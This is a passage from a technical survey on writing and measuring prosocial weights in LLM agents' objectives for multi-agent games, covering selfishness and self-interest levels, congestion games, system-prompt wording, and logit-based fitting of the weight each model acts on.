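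Huang and colleagues prove that if an equilibrium's total payoff is below the maximum, a large enough weight λ makes every agent prefer the outcome with the highest total to that equilibrium. This doesn't help in a stag hunt, because even selfish hunters already prefer the stag. They lack assurance that the others will hunt it too, and no objective can provide that assurance.

Coordination is harder still when the best outcome requires the agents to do different things. Willis and colleagues illustrate this with a three-player game called Too Many Cooks in Prison, where the players might be citizens deciding whether to pay tax to a government that wastes any excess. The total payoff is 6 if all three cooperate, 7 if exactly two do, 5 if one does and 0 if nobody does. Once w reaches 0.4, each of the three outcomes with a single defector is an equilibrium, but a shared weight doesn't determine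 which agent defects. Even if all three agents maximise the total, identical agents choosing independently can average at most 6.25, which they achieve when each cooperates with probability 5/6. To average 7, they need to communicate or have a prompt that assigns the roles. Willis and colleagues propose that the players pick the defector in advance and then agree on unequal transfers that make the chosen arrangement dominant.

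### Two general measures

Apt and Schäfer define the selfishness level of a game as the smallest λ at which some outcome with the highest total is a Nash equilibrium. To calculate it, start from such an outcome and list every change of action by which one player would gain. For each change, divide the player's gain by the fall in the total, a ratio that Apt and Schäfer call the appeal factor. The largest appeal factor is the λ needed to hold that outcome in place. If several outcomes tie for the highest total, the one that needs the smallest λ sets the level. (A player who would gain by moving from one tied outcome to another costs the group nothing, so no λ will hold the first outcome in place.)

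In the reference prisoner's dilemma, a player who abandons mutual cooperation gains 2 points and lowers the total by 1, so the selfishness level is 2. The result doesn't change if the designer measures payoffs in cents instead of dollars, or adds the same bonus to every outcome.

The measure also covers games that are not obviously dilemmas. Suppose one agent must use a server that costs $10, while another can either split that cost or rent a small server alone for $2. The second agent saves $3 by renting alone but raises the joint bill by $2, so it needs a λ of 1.5 to keep sharing. Apt and Schäfer show that in games of this type, where each player picks one facility and its users split the cost equally, the required λ is at most r/2 − 1 (or zero, if that is negative), where r is the ratio of the highest facility cost to the lowest, regardless of the number of players.

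Some games, including Apt and Schäfer's version of the tragedy of the commons, have an infinite selfishness level, but a finite weight can still bring agents close to the best outcome. Suppose two agents each decide how much to harvest, and every unit is worth 12 minus the total harvest. The best total harvest is 6 units, worth 36, while selfish agents take 4 units each, worth 32 together. At the best harvest, taking slightly more benefits the agent and barely reduces the group's total, so the appeal factor has no upper limit and no finite λ gets the agents to exactly 6. Yet at λ = 2 they take about 3.27 units each, worth 35.7 together. If they can harvest only whole units, λ = 2 is enough to keep them at 3 each.

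Willis and colleagues define the self-interest level as the largest share of its own earnings that each player can keep under equal reward exchange while cooperation is dominant for everyone. A self-interest level of 0.6 therefore means a minimum weight of 0.4. Dominance is a stricter condition than equilibrium, which is all the selfishness level requires. In the reference prisoner's dilemma both measures give w = 0.4, because it takes more weight to make cooperation the better reply to a cooperator than to a defector. In the version where mutual cooperation pays 4 and mutual defection pays 2, the selfishness level corresponds to w = 0.2 and the self-interest level to w = 0.4. At w = 0.3, agents that trusted each other would keep cooperating, but agents that started out defecting would have no reason to stop.

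Every stag hunt has a selfishness level of zero, since hunting stag is already an equilibrium for selfish players. For agents that cannot communicate and have no shared history, the self-interest level is the better guide, but it may not exist outside Willis and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma. For example, in the stag hunt where hunting hare gives each player 2, no amount of reward exchange, up to equal sharing, makes hunting stag the dominant strategy.

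They also calculate a general version in which players can share different amounts with different co-players. Suppose three players sit in a circle, and each can give up 1 point so that the next player gains 3. If each player shares equally with the other two, it must give away 40% of its earnings, half of which goes to a player whose behaviour doesn't affect it. If each shares only with the player whose cooperation benefits it, 25% is enough, however large the circle is. In a prompt, this corresponds to a weight of 0.25 on the one agent that the action helps and none on the rest.

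Linear programming can find these shares, but the payoff table at least doubles in size with each extra player. Willis and colleagues' program took 86 seconds for 17 players, and each additional player roughly tripled the time.

### Games played over time

Repeating a one-round game a known number of times doesn't change its self-interest level. No later round depends on what happens in the last one, so cooperation there needs as much weight as in the one-round game. The same reasoning then applies to the round before it, and so on back to the first.

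Nobody can write out the payoff table for a game in which players move around a map and use up resources, so Willis and colleagues estimated the self-interest level by experiment. They used reinforcement learning in three environments from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test games. They first trained selfish agents, adding players one at a time. They then gradually raised the share of reward the agents exchanged, training them further at each step, and looked for the largest share agents could keep with the group's total reward not statistically worse than the best measured. Starting from selfish agents made the test demanding, because the agents had to abandon habits that had earned them reward.

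In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that grow back more slowly as a patch empties, and not at all once it is bare. The group's average reward was 295 when agents kept 33% of their own rewards and 540 when they kept 29%. In Clean Up, seven agents also pick apples, but the apples grow only if someone cleans a river. The average reward rose from 4,173 when agents kept 29% to 4,613 when they kept 25%. In a recorded run with reward exchange, one agent became a full-time cleaner and got its reward from its share of the others' harvest.

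The estimates correspond to a w of about 0.67 to 0.71 in Commons Harvest and 0.71 to 0.75 in Clean Up. With seven players, an agent using these weights values its own apple two to three times as much as another agent's. The Clean Up estimate is less certain. The researchers trained five sets of agents and treated a difference as real if its p-value was below 0.1. The difference between keeping 29% and keeping 25% had a p-value of 0.06, so the self-interest level would have been one step higher under the usual cut-off of 0.05.

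Both figures also depend on where training begins. When Willis and colleagues started instead with agents that had never met other players, agents that kept slightly more than the estimated level also learned to cooperate, though more slowly. A language model doesn't start with habits learned from selfish play in the same game, so it might cooperate at a lower weight. But it might also misjudge the long-term effects of its actions and fail to cooperate even at a higher weight.

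Those long-term effects can overturn a calculation based on a single move, as happened in the third environment, Externality Mushrooms. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, and a green one gives 2 points shared equally among all five agents. An agent that eats green instead of red gets 0.6 points less and gives each of the others 0.4, so the shortcut gives a threshold of 0.6. But each mushroom eaten makes more of its own colour grow. Willis and colleagues found that over a whole game even a selfish agent does better by eating green mushrooms, because the others then eat more green ones too. Reward exchange brought no improvement. The total was highest when one agent played the more selfish strategy, so by their test the game was not a social dilemma. Where possible, a developer should apply the threshold formula to the consequences of a whole strategy rather than a single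 move.

### Congestion games

Putting more weight on others can make outcomes worse in some games, although in all the worked games so far it either helped or made no difference, at least up to equal weight. Huang and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Caragiannis and others that altruism can be harmful in congestion games, in which players choose among resources, such as roads, that get worse for each user as more players choose them. Huang and colleagues point out that these games are not social dilemmas, because no action is always the cooperative one. The best road depends on which roads the others take.

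A small example shows how the harm can arise. Two delivery agents can each take a north road or a south road. Each road takes 10 minutes if one agent uses it and 20 if both do. The north road is on the first agent's way and the south road is on the second's, and taking the wrong road adds a 15-minute detour. Suppose both agents are on the wrong road, so each trip takes 25 minutes. If the first agent switches to the north road, it shares that road with the second. The first agent's trip falls to 20 minutes, but the second's rises to 35, so the total rises from 50 minutes to 55.

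A selfish agent moves anyway. The other agent then moves to its own road too, and both trips take 10 minutes. An agent with w above 1/3 stays where it is, since moving would save it 5 minutes but add 10 to the other agent's trip. Two such agents can stay at a total of 50 minutes when 20 was possible.

The weight adds a second, much worse equilibrium that selfish agents would leave. Each agent using its own road is still an equilibrium at every λ, so the result is consistent with Huang and colleagues' guarantee for optimal equilibria. It is also consistent with Apt and Schäfer's proof that every congestion game with finitely many players and options has a finite selfishness level, because their measure requires only that one equilibrium be optimal. Before giving routing or scheduling agents a weight on others' payoffs, a developer should therefore look for bad outcomes that no single agent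 can improve without first making the total worse.

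## Writing the objective into the system prompt

A developer who has chosen a formula and a weight can express them in the system prompt as a trait word, a goal stated in words, the formula itself, a set of example choices, or a payoff table with the weighting already applied. The model has to rely on its training for whatever the prompt leaves out.

### Trait words

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses two system prompts that differ by one word, "generous" or "selfish", to describe a decision maker who then divides $100 with another player. "Selfish" clearly means keeping the $100 here, but a generous person might give $20, $50 or all of it, so the prompt leaves the amount to the model. A fixed weight w on the other player's payoff wouldn't help a developer who wanted the agent to give $30, because the agent would keep everything if w were below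 0.5 and give everything away if it were above 0.5.

Phelps and Russell's character descriptions are longer but no more exact. Their altruists include a social worker "focused on supporting the most vulnerable members of society" and an environmentalist who protects the planet "even at personal cost". Neither description mentions the investment partner who receives the other payoff, and an environmentalist could reasonably take the partner's money and spend it on forests. Phelps and Russell deliberately left payoffs out so that the same description would work in any game. The main advantage of a trait is that it still applies when nobody has put numbers on the outcomes. They also wrote three descriptions for each disposition, a precaution worth copying, so that their results would not depend on a single phrase.

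Zhang and colleagues replaced "competitive" with "hyper-competitive" because the plain word need not mean maximising the gap between two players. A model can also change its reading of a trait word during a dialogue. In one sample they print, a model first described an altruist as someone who sacrifices their own interests for others. It then said that others' well-being was "just as important as my own", and finally adopted the goal of maximising both players' well-being through equal shares. Those descriptions fit three different formulas, all of which favour 85 coins for each player over 85 for the model and 50 for the other player. The model chose the second option, explaining that the 85 would go to the other player.

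### Goals in words

A goal stated in words specifies the quantity to maximise, so the model only has to work out how each action affects it. Huang and colleagues instruct their fishing agents to "maximize your own catch of fish" or to "maximize your group overall catch of fish". Both versions include "you want only to", which rules out a mixture of the two goals. The first goal corresponds to λ = 0 and the second to λ = ∞, which in a group of five is equivalent to w = 0.8. An instruction to "care somewhat about the group" would cover the values in between, but the model would have to choose one.

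A goal can also restrict how an agent earns its payoff. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), models write programs that play against each other, and one type of agent has the goal of maximising its own payoff while avoiding deception and exploitation. This objective puts no weight on the other player's payoff, but the agent will pass up gains that it regards as exploitation. The model has to decide whether defecting against a cooperator is exploitation.

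Another option is to list what the agent should consider. The prompt in *Exploit or conform?* (2026) gives the payoffs in dollars and the percentage of a population who think cooperation is good, then directs the model's attention to particular parts of its utility. Unless the list includes weights, the model decides how to trade the considerations off. The experimenters can remove one passage at a time to see which ones affect the model's choices, and a developer could test a prompt the same way.

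### Formulas

The instruction "Maximise 0.6 × your points + 0.4 × the other player's points" leaves the model little to infer about the objective, but the model still has to do the arithmetic. It must find both players' payoffs for each combination of moves, weight them, and compare its actions. If the best action depends on the other player's move, it must also predict that move. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent needs this prediction if it puts a weight of 0.3 on the other player's points, but not if the weight is 0.45, because cooperating is then better against either move.

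A single fixed weight is much easier for a model to apply than an objective with several terms, because each extra term adds work. For example, the utility function that Lu and colleagues use for training combines four quantities: the agent's expected payoff, its payoff if the other player used the same strategy, and the expected amounts by which it falls behind or gets ahead. A model prompted with that function would have to calculate all four for every strategy it considered.

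### SVO profiles

A prompt can also describe the agent's social value orientation (SVO). *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, 2025) does this in Port of Mars, a game in which five settlers divide their resources between maintaining a shared base and earning points for themselves. Each player gets an SVO angle of −15°, 0°, 15°, 30° or 60°. An explanation of SVO lists four categories: altruism above 57.15°, prosocial from 22.45° to 57.15°, individualism from −12.04° to 22.45°, and competitiveness below −12.04°. It also defines the angle as the value a player puts on their own results divided by the value they put on everyone else's. Read literally, this definition reverses the scale, since a larger angle would mean a more selfish player. The list of categories gives the correct direction, but a model that had only the definition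 might get it backwards.

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) uses a system prompt that lists six choices between splits of points, taken from a human participant's answers to the standard SVO questionnaire. The prompt adds that "you must act accordingly during other tasks", then gives the resulting SVO score in degrees and a label. The model must then apply these preferences in the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game and take the larger share of a growing pot.

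The six choices do not determine the weight precisely. An agent with any fixed w from 0.34 to 0.47 would answer all six questions the same way and score 37°. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, an agent at 0.35 should defect on a cooperator, while an agent at 0.45 should cooperate. The "prosocial" label is even less precise, because its range of angles corresponds to weights from 0.29 to 0.61. Profiles suit Saponara and colleagues' aim of reproducing the variety of human behaviour better than they suit a developer who wants one particular weight.

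The table compares how precisely the published prompts state a weight.

| Prompts | Wording | Weight stated |
|---|---|---|
| Phelps and Russell | "selfless philanthropist", "cunning strategist" | No number |
| Huang and colleagues | "your own catch", "your group overall catch" | Extremes only: w = 0 and, for five agents, w = 0.8 |
| Slumbers and colleagues | An angle and four categories | A number, equivalent to w from −0.37 to 0.63 |
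| Saponara and colleagues | Six choices, a score and a label | A number, with choices that fit a range of weights |

### What a complete instruction fixes

Even an instruction that includes a number can leave several questions open. A complete one settles the following.

1. Who counts as another agent. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), agents sit on a network and earn points only from games with their neighbours, so "the others" could mean the neighbours or the whole network. Among competing sellers, a weight on the other agents' payoffs favours high prices, because the formula leaves out the customers who pay them.

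2. Whether the agent weighs raw payoffs. The network experiment rescales neighbours' payoffs before showing them, to adjust for how many connections each agent has. An agent with four neighbours sees double the true earnings of a neighbour that has two. This doesn't affect the stated objective there, which is to "maximize your own ECUs" (the game's currency). If the agent also had to weigh its neighbours' payoffs, the rescaling would double the weight on that neighbour.

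3. Whether to use the sum or the average of others' payoffs. Slumbers and colleagues define SVO using the average, but the explanation in their prompt mentions only "the outcomes of others". A 30° player that averages across the four others values its own point as much as about seven points for one of them. If it sums their payoffs instead, the figure is less than two.

4. Whether the objective covers one round or the whole game. Huang and colleagues' line "Reward adds up every month" does this job. Their lake starts with 100 fish, and the remaining stock doubles each month up to that limit. An agent maximising the group's catch for this month alone would want the group to take all 100 at once, whereas taking 50 a month yields 600 over the year.

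5. What to do when others' payoffs are unknown. One of Huang and colleagues' two-player scenarios, about rival retail chains, lists only the points that "you receive", so a prosocial agent has to guess what its rival receives. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that models without this information consistently assume that the other agent's utility has the same structure as their own. That is a poor guess if a delay costs one agent a point and the other ten. The prompt can supply a default value or instruct the agent to ask.

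6. Which instruction takes priority. Like Phelps and Russell's instruction to earn money, the Port of Mars rules can conflict with a player's assigned role. They begin by telling all players, including the 60° altruist, that their job is "to earn more points than the other players", which is a competitive objective. There is also the question of what the agent has permission to give away. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner argue that an agent with access to someone's finances shouldn't make gifts without permission, so a prompt that asks for sacrifices should set a limit on them.

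7. Whether to repeat the objective at each decision. Huang and colleagues apply it at every step of a negotiation and again when the agent acts. Slumbers and colleagues, who found that players with the full game history in their prompt could forget the rules, restate each player's identity in every phase of the game. Phelps and Russell state the role once, at the start of a six-round conversation. Repetition costs a few words and seems sensible in a long game, where the original instruction may be thousands of words back.

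### An example with w = 0.4 and three players

The following prompt is an untested illustration. In it, three delivery agents share a van, and each plan for the van earns points for all of them.

> You are Agent A, and you act for your operator in a game with Agents B and C. In each of the six rounds, a random draw picks one agent to choose the van's plan, and a table shows how many points each plan gives A, B and C. Your objective is to maximise 0.6 × your own points + 0.4 × the average of B's and C's points, added up over all six rounds. Count nobody else's points. Use the points exactly as the table gives them, whatever you think B and C want. If the table leaves out an agent's points, ask the organiser for them. If you get no answer, assume 5 points and say so. This objective takes priority over general advice to win or to be helpful, but not over your operator's rules. You may choose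 plans that lose you points, but you may not give away money or anything else outside the game. Before you choose, calculate every plan's score on this objective, then choose the plan with the highest score. If two plans tie, choose the one that gives you more points.

The program that runs the game would repeat the objective in every message that asks for a choice. Suppose the draw picks Agent A in the last round, so its choice cannot affect later rounds. It should make this calculation:

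| Plan | A | B | C | Average of B and C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7.2 + 0.8 = 8.0 |
| East | 10 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 6.0 + 2.4 = 8.4 |
| South | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4.2 + 2.8 = 7.0 |
| West | 4 | 16 | 6 | 11 | 2.4 + 4.4 = 6.8 |

The agent should choose East. In an earlier round, it would also have to estimate whether B and C would return a favour or retaliate when their turn came.

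If the developer had written only "Get good results for your operator, but be considerate towards the other agents," each of the four plans would fit some reasonable reading of that sentence.

| Reading of "be considerate" | Plan |
|---|---|
| Earn as much as possible, and be polite about it | North |
| Give up a little when the others gain a lot | East |
| Give everyone the same | South |
| Help whoever would get the least | South |
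| Treat everyone's points as equally important | West |

Adding a number doesn't necessarily solve the problem. An agent told to "put a weight of 0.4 on the other agents' points" will choose East if it averages their points, but West if it adds them up, because adding gives West a score of 11.2 and East 10.8.

To rewrite the vague sentence, the developer first has to decide which reading they meant. If they meant the second, with w = 0.4 on the average, a short version is "Score each plan as 3 × your points + B's points + C's points, and choose the highest." These scores are five times those calculated above, so the ranking is the same, with East at 42, North at 40, South at 35 and West at 34. This version also avoids decimals and the word "average", which makes it easier for the model to apply and for a person to check the model's work.

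### A table with the weighting already done

The developer can also calculate the scores in advance and give the agent only the results: North 8.0, East 8.4, South 7.0 and West 6.8. The instruction then becomes "choose the plan with the highest score". The model has no arithmetic to get wrong and cannot confuse its own payoff with someone else's, as the model in Zhang and colleagues' dialogue did.

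The developer must know everyone's payoffs for every outcome before the agent chooses. That is easy in a matrix game but rarely possible in open-ended work such as negotiating a contract. The scores also do not show who receives what. The agent cannot tell from a score of 6.8 that West gives 16 points to B and 4 to the agent, so it cannot notice that a plan is unfair, explain to its operator what it gave up, or offer B a trade.

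If players move at the same time, a transformed table can also mislead the agent about what the others will do. Suppose an agent with w = 0.3 plays the prisoner's dilemma against a selfish player, who will defect. The agent should cooperate, because cooperating is worth 1.5 to it and defecting is worth 1. But if the developer has transformed both players' payoffs, the table shows a game of chicken, in which the other player appears to prefer to cooperate when the agent defects. An agent that believes the table may defect, hoping the other player will cooperate. The developer should transform only the agent's own payoffs and leave the selfish player's unchanged.

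The prompt must not apply the weight again if the payoffs already include it. For example, if both players' payoffs in a two-player game include a weight of 0.4, an agent told to use w = 0.4 gives the other player's original payoff a weight of 0.48.

A compromise is to show the original points and have a program add a column of scores, as in the table of van plans. The agent can then see who receives what and doesn't have to calculate the scores. But the developer still needs to know the payoffs, and a model that sees both sets of numbers may choose by its own points instead of the score.

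## Measuring the weight an agent acts on

Suppose an agent with a stated weight of 0.45 cooperates in 70 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. That rate doesn't show whether the agent is acting on the 0.45. Training may have given the model a habit of picking whatever looks cooperative. The agent may be selfish but expect its partner to return the favour. Or it may sometimes misjudge which move scores higher. The cause matters because the developer can't change a habit by changing the number in the prompt, and an agent that cooperates to get cooperation back will stop when its partner can't return it.

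Hope of a return can look very much like concern for the other player. In one experiment in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, two agents repeatedly choose how much to produce, and each earns 15 × its own quantity − its own quantity × the total quantity. Selfish agents settle at 5 units and a payoff of 25 each, while 3.75 units each would pay them 28.1. The prompts tell each agent to maximise its own cumulative payoff. The researchers nevertheless describe the agents' choices with the function

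own payoff + θ × other's payoff − (γ/2) × (difference between the two quantities)².

Here θ is the same as Ledyard's a, so θ = 1 corresponds to w = 0.5, and γ penalises producing a different amount from the other agent. For each round, the researchers solve for the θ that makes the agent's quantity a best reply. Both agents started at 5 units (θ = 0). One cut its output to 4 (θ = 0.4) and the other followed. By round five both were producing 3.75 (θ = 1), but in the last round θ fell back to 0. An agent acting on a fixed weight of 0.5 would have kept its output down to the end.

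This method makes no allowance for error, and the fitted weight can change when the agent's behaviour doesn't. The first agent produced 3.75 units in each of three successive rounds, but its fitted θ rose from 0.5 to 0.875 to 1 because its partner was producing less. Each round also gives only one equation for two unknowns, θ and γ. When the researchers made the partner overproduce, they reported θ = 0 and γ = 1 for the agent's response, but θ = 0.1 and γ = 1.9 fitted it equally well.

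### Choices that separate the causes

A better test uses one-off choices in which the other player has no move left and the two won't meet again. In each, the agent can give up g points so that the other player gains b. By the threshold formula w > g/(g + b), it should do so if b is more than (1 − w)/w times g. An agent with w = 0.25 should therefore give up 1 point if the other player gains more than 3. The table shows what an agent should do at four stated weights when g = 1.

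| Stated w | Other gains 1 | Other gains 2 | Other gains 4 | Other gains 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| 0.1 | Keep | Keep | Keep | Give |
| 0.25 | Keep | Keep | Give | Give |
| 0.4 | Keep | Give | Give | Give |

The agent's switching point moves from row to row if it follows the prompt, but the rows look alike if it acts on a trained habit. Errors show up as choices out of order, such as giving when the other player gains 2 but not when the other player gains 4, or as different answers to the same question. It also helps to include a few choices in which giving up a point makes the other player lose a point too. No weight from 0 to 1 justifies giving up the point in these cases, so an agent that does so is making a mistake or reacting to the wording.

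Some of the test should use games, because a model may treat a plain question about splitting points differently from a strategic decision. In these games, the prompt should fix the other player's move, for example by saying that the other player has already cooperated. Otherwise the result also depends on what the agent expects the other player to do. If an agent in the reference prisoner's dilemma thinks the other player will cooperate with probability p, it needs a weight above (1 + p)/5 to cooperate. This threshold ranges from 0.2 to 0.4, depending on a belief that the experimenter cannot observe.

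### Allowing for error

Models often answer the same question differently on different runs. Economists describe this kind of inconsistency with the logit choice rule,

P = 1/(1 + exp(−βΔU)).

P is the probability of cooperating, and ΔU is how much higher cooperating scores than defecting on the agent's objective. The precision β measures how closely choices follow the scores. At β = 0 the agent picks either move with equal probability, and as β grows it picks the higher-scoring move more often.

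In the reference prisoner's dilemma against a known cooperator, ΔU = 3 − (5 − 5w) = 5w − 2. At w = 0.5, ΔU = 0.5, and the agent cooperates with probability 0.73 if β = 2 and 0.98 if β = 8, even though its weight is the same.

Conversely, different weights can produce the same cooperation rate, which is a worse problem for anyone trying to infer a weight. Against a known defector, ΔU is 5w − 1, which gives the last column below.

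| w | β | Cooperates with a cooperator | Cooperates with a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.425 | 8 | 73% | Over 99% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 73% | 95% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 73% | 88% |

An experimenter who saw only the 73% rate would have to assume a value for β, and the estimated weight would depend on that assumption. The weight and the noise therefore have to be fitted together, using choices with different stakes. Two rates are enough here. The log odds of cooperating, ln(P/(1 − P)), equal βΔU, and ΔU is 1 point higher against a defector, so the difference between the two log odds is β. Rates of 73% and 95% give log odds of about 1 and 3, so β is about 2. The 73% rate then gives 2 × (5w − 2) = 1, so w = 0.5.

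A third parameter can represent habit. Suppose the agent's log odds of giving are βΔU + c, where c is a tendency to give (or keep) regardless of the payoffs. Writing out ΔU gives

log odds = βw × b − β(1 − w) × g + c.

This is an ordinary logistic regression of the agent's choices on b and g. If the coefficient on b is 0.6 and the coefficient on g is −1.8, then β is 0.6 + 1.8 = 2.4 and w is 0.6/2.4 = 0.25. The experimenter has to vary g as well as b, because if g is always 1 point, an agent with these values and no habit (c = 0) makes the same choices as one with w = 0.4, β = 1.5 and a habit of keeping (c = −0.9).

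If an agent always makes the same choice, no statistical method can recover a precise weight. An agent that always cooperates with a known cooperator probably has a weight above 0.4, but that weight could be 0.45 or 0.95. Constant defection likewise gives only an upper bound. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) had a similar problem in *LLM economicus?* when they fitted Fehr and Schmidt's formula to play in the ultimatum game. Llama 2 13B rejected every offer, so its fitted dislike of being behind was too large to plot. The remedy is to keep adding harder choices, such as giving up 2 points so that the other player gains 1, until the agent refuses some.

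### Fitted weights for five models

Huang and colleagues used the logit rule to estimate λ in uninstructed play. Each model played 30 one-round scenarios, based on the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, against a copy of itself. The copy's move wasn't fixed, so they assumed that each player responds, with logit noise, to the actual probability that the other cooperates. Economists call the resulting pair of probabilities a quantal response equilibrium. They scaled each game so that its largest payoff in absolute value was 1, then searched for the λ and β that made the observed moves most likely. For the 95% intervals, they re-estimated both parameters on 300 random resamples, drawing whole games instead of individual plays because they wanted to know how the models would behave in new games.

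The table gives their estimates, with λ also converted to w.

| Model | λ | Equivalent w | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.11 (0 to 0.36) | 0.09 (0 to 0.21) | 4.26 (2.93 to 7.34) |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0 (0 to 0) | 0 (0 to 0) | 2.30 (1.32 to 3.73) |
| GPT-4o | 4.10 (3.28 to 10) | 0.45 (0.43 to 0.48) | 0.50 (0.10 to 0.58) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 (0 to 0.05) | 0 (0 to 0.05) | 7.19 (5.77 to 11.16) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (0 to 0.20) | 0 (0 to 0.14) | 9.63 (7.30 to 20) |

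Huang and colleagues treat GPT-4o's λ of 4.10 as a lower bound, though 3.28, where its interval begins, is a safer one. The interval ends at 10 only because that was the highest value they searched. The data don't set an upper limit because GPT-4o's β is low, meaning its choices were quite erratic, and not because it always cooperated. When β is small, the predicted choices depend mainly on β × λ, so a larger λ with a smaller β fits nearly as well. The uncertainty looks much less serious in terms of w, because every λ from 3.28 upwards corresponds to a w between 0.43 and 0.5.

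GPT-4o's fitted values also show how misleading a cooperation rate can be. Two agents with these values would each cooperate about 63% of the time in the reference prisoner's dilemma, but with the same weight and no noise, they would always cooperate.

The interval for GPT-5.4 Mini runs from 0 to 0 because the search excluded negative values, so it doesn't show that the estimate is precise. Huang and colleagues found that a negative λ would have fitted better, meaning the model played more competitively than a selfish agent would. The estimates also depend on the assumption that each copy correctly anticipates the other. In a stag hunt, a model that was too optimistic about its partner would hunt the stag more often, and that optimism could appear in the fit as concern for the partner's payoff.

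### The SVO slider

Many researchers instead take their measure from psychology, where the SVO slider task is the standard SVO questionnaire. Each of its six questions offers nine ways to split points between oneself and another person. In one question, the options run from 100 points for oneself and 50 for the other person to 50 for oneself and 100 for the other. In another, the chooser always gets 85 and decides how many points, from 15 to 85, the other person gets. The score is the payoff angle introduced earlier, measured from a centre of 50 points each. The task has some features of a good test, since the choices are one-off and cover several exchange rates, and the other person makes no move.

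The slider measure's single score combines the weight with everything else that affects the answers. In one question the agent gets 85 whichever option it picks, so a purely selfish agent is indifferent there, and its score can be anywhere from −8° to 8° depending on its choice. An agent that chose at random throughout would score about 23° on average, at the border between "individualist" and "prosocial". In 2023, Zhang and colleagues compared slider scores with the orientation each prompt had asked for and found that models tended towards neutral values over pronounced ones. Some random answering would pull scores in the same direction.

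Saponara and colleagues tested how stable the score is in eight current models, with no social value orientation in the prompt. They calculated each model's scores from the probabilities it assigned to the nine options, with reasoning turned off. They prompted each model to choose as a participant and, separately, to predict what a participant would choose. They also reversed the order of the options, which leaves the available splits unchanged. On average, scores were higher when models predicted someone else's choice and lower when the order was reversed. Most models' scores changed little between the two prompts, but GPT-5.4's went from self-interested to prosocial with the options in their standard order. Reversing the order lowered the scores of Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4-Nano and raised GPT-5.4's.

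Saponara and colleagues also found no overall relation between a model's uninstructed slider score and how it played the centipede game by default. A slider score is therefore a poor substitute for testing an agent in the kind of game it will face.

### Fitting preferences and mistakes together

The logit rule allows for only one kind of mistake, but in a game with several rounds, an agent can also plan badly. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, built a model that estimates preferences and several kinds of imperfect decision-making at once. On the preference side, an agent maximises

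m × [(1 − w) × own payoff + w × other's payoff] − e × (gap between the payoffs) + v × environmental outcome.

The bracketed part is the usual mix, and m, e and v measure how much the agent cares about money, equality and the environment. The agent's behaviour also depends on a precision β, and it may discount later rounds, look only one round ahead, tend to repeat or avoid its last action, and sometimes pick at random. A small contribution to a common fund could come from a low w or from failing to look ahead. Abels and colleagues therefore use Bayesian methods to estimate all the parameters together, so that the uncertainty about w includes the possibility that poor planning caused the small contribution.

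The researchers tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three two-player games. One was a public goods game, one involved harvesting a shared resource, and in the third both players risked losing money if their joint contributions fell short of a threshold. Games lasted one to five rounds. The other player followed a fixed rule that was included in the prompt, so the agent didn't have to guess what its partner would do. For each game, the researchers generated 500 scenarios with different stakes, starting payoffs and partners, and ran 100 of them ten times each to see how much the answers varied. Each model played both without instructions about its preferences and under 24 personas, which described priorities in words. The models also answered 15 sets of one-off questions about preferences, including slider-type questions.

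Without a persona, all three models gave about equal weight to their own money and the other player's in the one-off questions, so w was about 0.5, but in every game w was close to zero. The difference remained in final rounds, where there is nothing left to plan for, so difficulty with looking ahead cannot fully explain it. A developer who had relied on the questions would have expected the agents to be far more generous in the games.

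Personas moved the fitted weights in the intended direction. In the games, w averaged 0.05 for personas meant to have a weight of 0 and 0.93 for those meant to have a weight of 1. Intermediate priorities were harder to tell apart. Personas whose priority on money (m) was meant to be 1/3 and 1/2 had average fitted values of 0.47 and 0.48. Fitted priorities could also vary between games. For personas that cared only about the environment, v was meant to be 1, but it averaged 0.99 in the threshold game and 0.42 in the shared-resource game. Since the prompts contained no numbers, some of these gaps may reflect how the models understood the words. The gaps don't show how accurately a model would follow a numerical weight.

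The best support for fitting preferences and behavioural parameters together comes from predictions. Abels and colleagues fitted their model to some scenarios and used it to predict choices in others. It predicted better than a version that fixed the preferences at the persona's intended values and refitted the behavioural parameters, and better than one that fitted the preferences but assumed nearly perfect planning and choice. Parameters fitted in one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that the agent followed its persona perfectly. But better prediction doesn't prove that the method has separated preferences from mistakes correctly, and Abels and colleagues acknowledge that more than one way of separating them may fit the data.

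### A short test protocol

Before trusting a fitted weight, a developer should rule out simpler explanations for the agent's choices.

1. Ask comprehension questions. The model should be able to state what each player receives for every combination of moves. Ross and colleagues fitted preferences only for models that passed such a test, and six of their nine models passed it for the ultimatum game. The problem has not gone away. On the comprehension test for the centipede game, most of Saponara and colleagues' models succeeded more than 97% of the time, but three succeeded less than 23% of the time.

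2. Check the weighted arithmetic separately. Give the model the formula and the payoffs, and ask for each option's score without asking for a choice. If the scores are wrong, the agent may be trying to follow the objective and failing. If they are right and the agent still chooses a lower-scoring option, the arithmetic isn't the problem.

3. Swap the labels and the order. Call the moves X and Y, exchange the names, and list the options in reverse. The agent should still choose the same payoffs.

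4. Paraphrase the instruction. Fit the weight separately for at least three wordings that state the same formula. Abels and colleagues used one wording for each persona, so they could not tell how much their estimates depended on it.

5. Rescale the payoffs. If every payoff is ten times as large, w should stay the same. The fitted β will fall to a tenth if the agent's choices don't change, because β depends on the size of a point.

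6. Test on games that played no part in writing the prompt. Repeat the test at several stated weights, such as 0, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.4, and compare each with the fitted weight and its interval. Calculate the interval by resampling games, as Huang and colleagues did, because a hundred runs of one game say little about how the agent will play the next.

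## Experiments in which the stated objective changed behaviour

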